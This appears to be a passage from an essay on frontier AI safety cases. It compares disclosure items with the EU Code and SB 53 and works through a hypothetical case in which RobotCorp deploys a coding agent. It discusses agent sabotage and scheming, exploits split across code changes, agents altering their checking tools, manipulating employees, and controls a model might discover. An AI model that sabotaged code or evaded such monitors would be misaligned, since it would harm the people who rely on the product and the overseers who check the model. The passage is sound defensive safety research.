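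| Item | Proposed by | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim, setting, period | DeepMind's external reviewers | Explanation of why risks are acceptable | Intended uses and a risk summary |
| 2. Exact system | The reviewers; Vishwarupe and colleagues | Description of the model | Basic facts about the model |
| 3. Background sources by step | Barnett and Thiergart, for assumptions | Background information, without the steps | No requirement |
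| 4. Weight of earlier data | Inference | Only for "similarly safe" models | No requirement |
| 5. Selection rule and tests | The reviewers, for test designs; the rest is inference | Relevant results and random samples | Summary of results |
| 6. Contrary evidence | Defence Standard 00-56; the reviewers | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| 7. Voiding conditions | The reviewers; Lee and colleagues | Foreseeable conditions | No requirement |
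| 8. Alternative backgrounds | Inference | Safety margins that allow for uncertainty | No requirement |
| 9. Restricted evidence | The reviewers; Vishwarupe and colleagues | Full report to the regulator | Reasons for removals |
| 10. Cut-off and updates | Lee and colleagues, for updates; the cut-off is inference | Updates, normally every six months for top models | Summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months |

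A developer can use one document for both laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary AI company, draws on both and includes sections on what a model report contains and when to update it.

### A worked entry: RobotCorp

RobotCorp, an imaginary company in the August 2026 study by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, makes robots that share workspaces with people, for example in car factories. It wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The researchers first asked whether to deploy the agent. They couldn't resolve the doubts about DeepMind's safety case, so they asked instead whether RobotCorp should pay for more controls and evidence. Their case therefore doesn't argue that the agent is safe today.

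The entry below fills in all ten items. Where the study gives no answer, the table supplies an invented one.

| Item | RobotCorp's entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim, setting, period | The chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of products containing its code. Only product developers may use it. | Study |
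| 2. Exact system | Gemini 2.5 with a stated model version, surrounding software and set of permissions. RobotCorp has tested no configuration yet. | Study |
| 3. Background sources by step | RobotCorp's existing safety case covers faults in human-written code. DeepMind's case supports the step that the agent can't sabotage code. A description of a highly skilled attacker sets the standard for code review. | Study |
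| 4. Weight of earlier data | Zero for DeepMind's test results, because they provide only weak evidence about real use. | Inference; the study plans to drop this branch |
| 5. Selection rule and tests | Planted faults, repeated attacks by a red team, exploits split across two to five code changes, a trial of reviewers, and a shutdown drill. RobotCorp will run all of them on every configuration and report every result. | Tests from study; rule invented |
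| 6. Contrary evidence | The checking tools may all miss the same faults. Nobody has an established way to check an agent's whole history of changes. Harmful code may already be in robots that customers own. | Study |
| 7. Voiding conditions | Any change to the model, software or permissions; confirmed sabotage; any sign that the agent can alter the checking tools. | Adapted from study |
| 8. Alternative backgrounds | If reviewers catch all 300 planted faults, confidence that they miss under 1% of faults is 95% if the faults are independent, and 27% if they are variants of 30. | Invented |
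| 9. Restricted evidence | The planted faults, which support the claim about code review. An outside assessor can see them, but the agent can't. | Invented |
| 10. Cut-off and updates | Background evidence up to 31 August 2026. RobotCorp reviews the case after three months or any change under item 7. | Period from study; the rest invented |

The confidence figures in item 8 use the uniform prior from the earlier example. After 300 independent faults with no misses, confidence that the miss rate is below 1% is 1 − 0.99^301, or 95%. The same test record gives 1 − 0.99^31, or 27%, if the 300 faults are ten near-copies each of 30 originals and each group gives RobotCorp no more evidence than a single test.

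Even the higher figure covers only one part of the argument. RobotCorp also relies on physical limits in the robots to stop bad code from hurting anyone. Suppose the agent attempts sabotage once, reviewers miss 1% of attempts, and the physical limits fail in 1 of every 400 cases that reviewers miss. The chance of harm is then 1 in 40,000, which is the maximum the study allows for sabotage through product code. Ten attempts would raise it to about 1 in 4,000.

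Writing the claim out also shows a problem with its arithmetic. The study splits the 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20,000 for harm from malicious people and 1 in 20,000 for all other harm. It then splits the second half into 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and scheming. But scheming could cause harm in two ways, through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances. The study assigns the whole 1 in 40,000 to the code and gives no figure for the other route. If that route also had a limit of 1 in 40,000, the total would be 1 in 8,000, above the limit in the top claim. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet set these shares, and that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 or assessed confidence in it.

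The study handles one piece of background evidence especially well. For the RobotCorp case, the researchers had adopted DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees. They withdrew it because no measurement could confirm or refute it, but left it in the document, marked as withdrawn. They replaced it with the share of planted attacks that RobotCorp's checks catch, which RobotCorp can test, when the attacker codes at least as well as its best reviewer and has read the entire review process.

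They also made item 7 partly automatic. After any change to the model, its software or its permissions, the agent can still propose code but can't merge it into the product until the new configuration passes the tests. This works better than relying on someone to remember that the safety case has lapsed.

The researchers also found gaps in their case by searching outside the AI literature. When they compared it with official British guidance on insider threats, they realized they hadn't considered whether the agent might manipulate employees or make a malicious employee more capable. More tests of the agent's code would not have revealed either gap.

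### Cost

The review of DeepMind's case took about four months of one person's time. A team of four, with two others supporting them, spent 12 weeks on RobotCorp's imaginary case and still had no test results or confidence estimate. A company that releases a new model every few months may reasonably say it can't do this for every release.

However, much of the work can be reused. A developer can use the same list of background sources for several claims and as a starting point for the next model's safety case. The amount of work can also depend on the danger. The EU Code generally expects state-of-the-art methods, but accepts a simpler method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that authors would need a few hours to list their safety claims with the scope and evidence for each, though producing the evidence takes far longer.

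A developer that leaves this work undone also shifts the burden to reviewers and to every business that builds on the model. The amount of work is therefore a good reason to ask less of developers of weak models, but a poor reason to exempt the few at the frontier. A developer short of time should start with items 2, 3 and 7, because its staff already know most of the answers.

### Secrecy

Publishing an attack method or the details of a monitor could help criminals and competitors. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers should withhold an assumption if publishing it would alert attackers to a new threat.

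When evidence is too sensitive to publish, the usual answer is confidential review. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that ethics boards already examine private medical records, and that security researchers show software flaws to a few trusted people before announcing them. AI companies can do something similar, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access to examples it withheld from the public.

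The shortage of reviewers may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Few people understand frontier safety testing, and many of them have worked with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who has collaborated with a paper's authors in the past five years, which protects independence but makes the shortage worse. Their pilot would handle at most five papers per conference.

AI developers also have to consider whether the model will read the safety case. RobotCorp assumes that its agent knows the whole review process, so publishing a description of it wouldn't weaken the argument. If a control works only while the model is unaware of it, the developer should say so under item 9, because a capable model may discover the control without reading anything the developer publishes.

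### Paperwork in place of understanding

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve whatever the company has already built. They think frontier AI is especially prone to this because its safety cases concentrate on finished models. To prevent this, they want developers to document choices about training data, keep a log of hazards, and record who accepted each remaining risk and why.

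A developer could fill in all ten items during the week before a release. Dating every entry would at least make that obvious, and a hazard log kept since the start of training would be much harder to produce at the last minute.

Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit the system it covers. The specification sets only what a developer must disclose and leaves the form of the argument open. Even so, an overworked regulator might check only that all ten boxes are filled in.

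Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases distorts people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This describes good practice, but the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case treated the aircraft's safety as settled. Greenblatt is concerned about what people do when they want a particular answer. Requiring contrary evidence should help, but only if someone with no stake in the release looks for it.

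A language model can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands, which makes the problem worse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would give no weight to material that RobotCorp's agent wrote, such as its own tests, unless someone establishes the same point independently. A developer should say which parts of its safety case an AI system wrote and who checked them.

They also propose testing the decision-maker, who would explain the argument without help, look for an error planted in it, and predict what would happen if an assumption changed. The decision-maker would then list what they didn't understand and say whether the decision depended on it. The researchers designed these tests but didn't run them, so nobody knows how well they work. But when team members wrote such statements about the RobotCorp case, they found gaps in their own understanding of an argument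 they had helped to build.

The prediction test suits background evidence especially well and takes only a few minutes. Before a board member at RobotCorp sees item 8, someone could tell them that the 300 planted faults were variants of just 30, and ask how that changes the 95% figure. A board member who says it makes little difference isn't ready to approve the agent.
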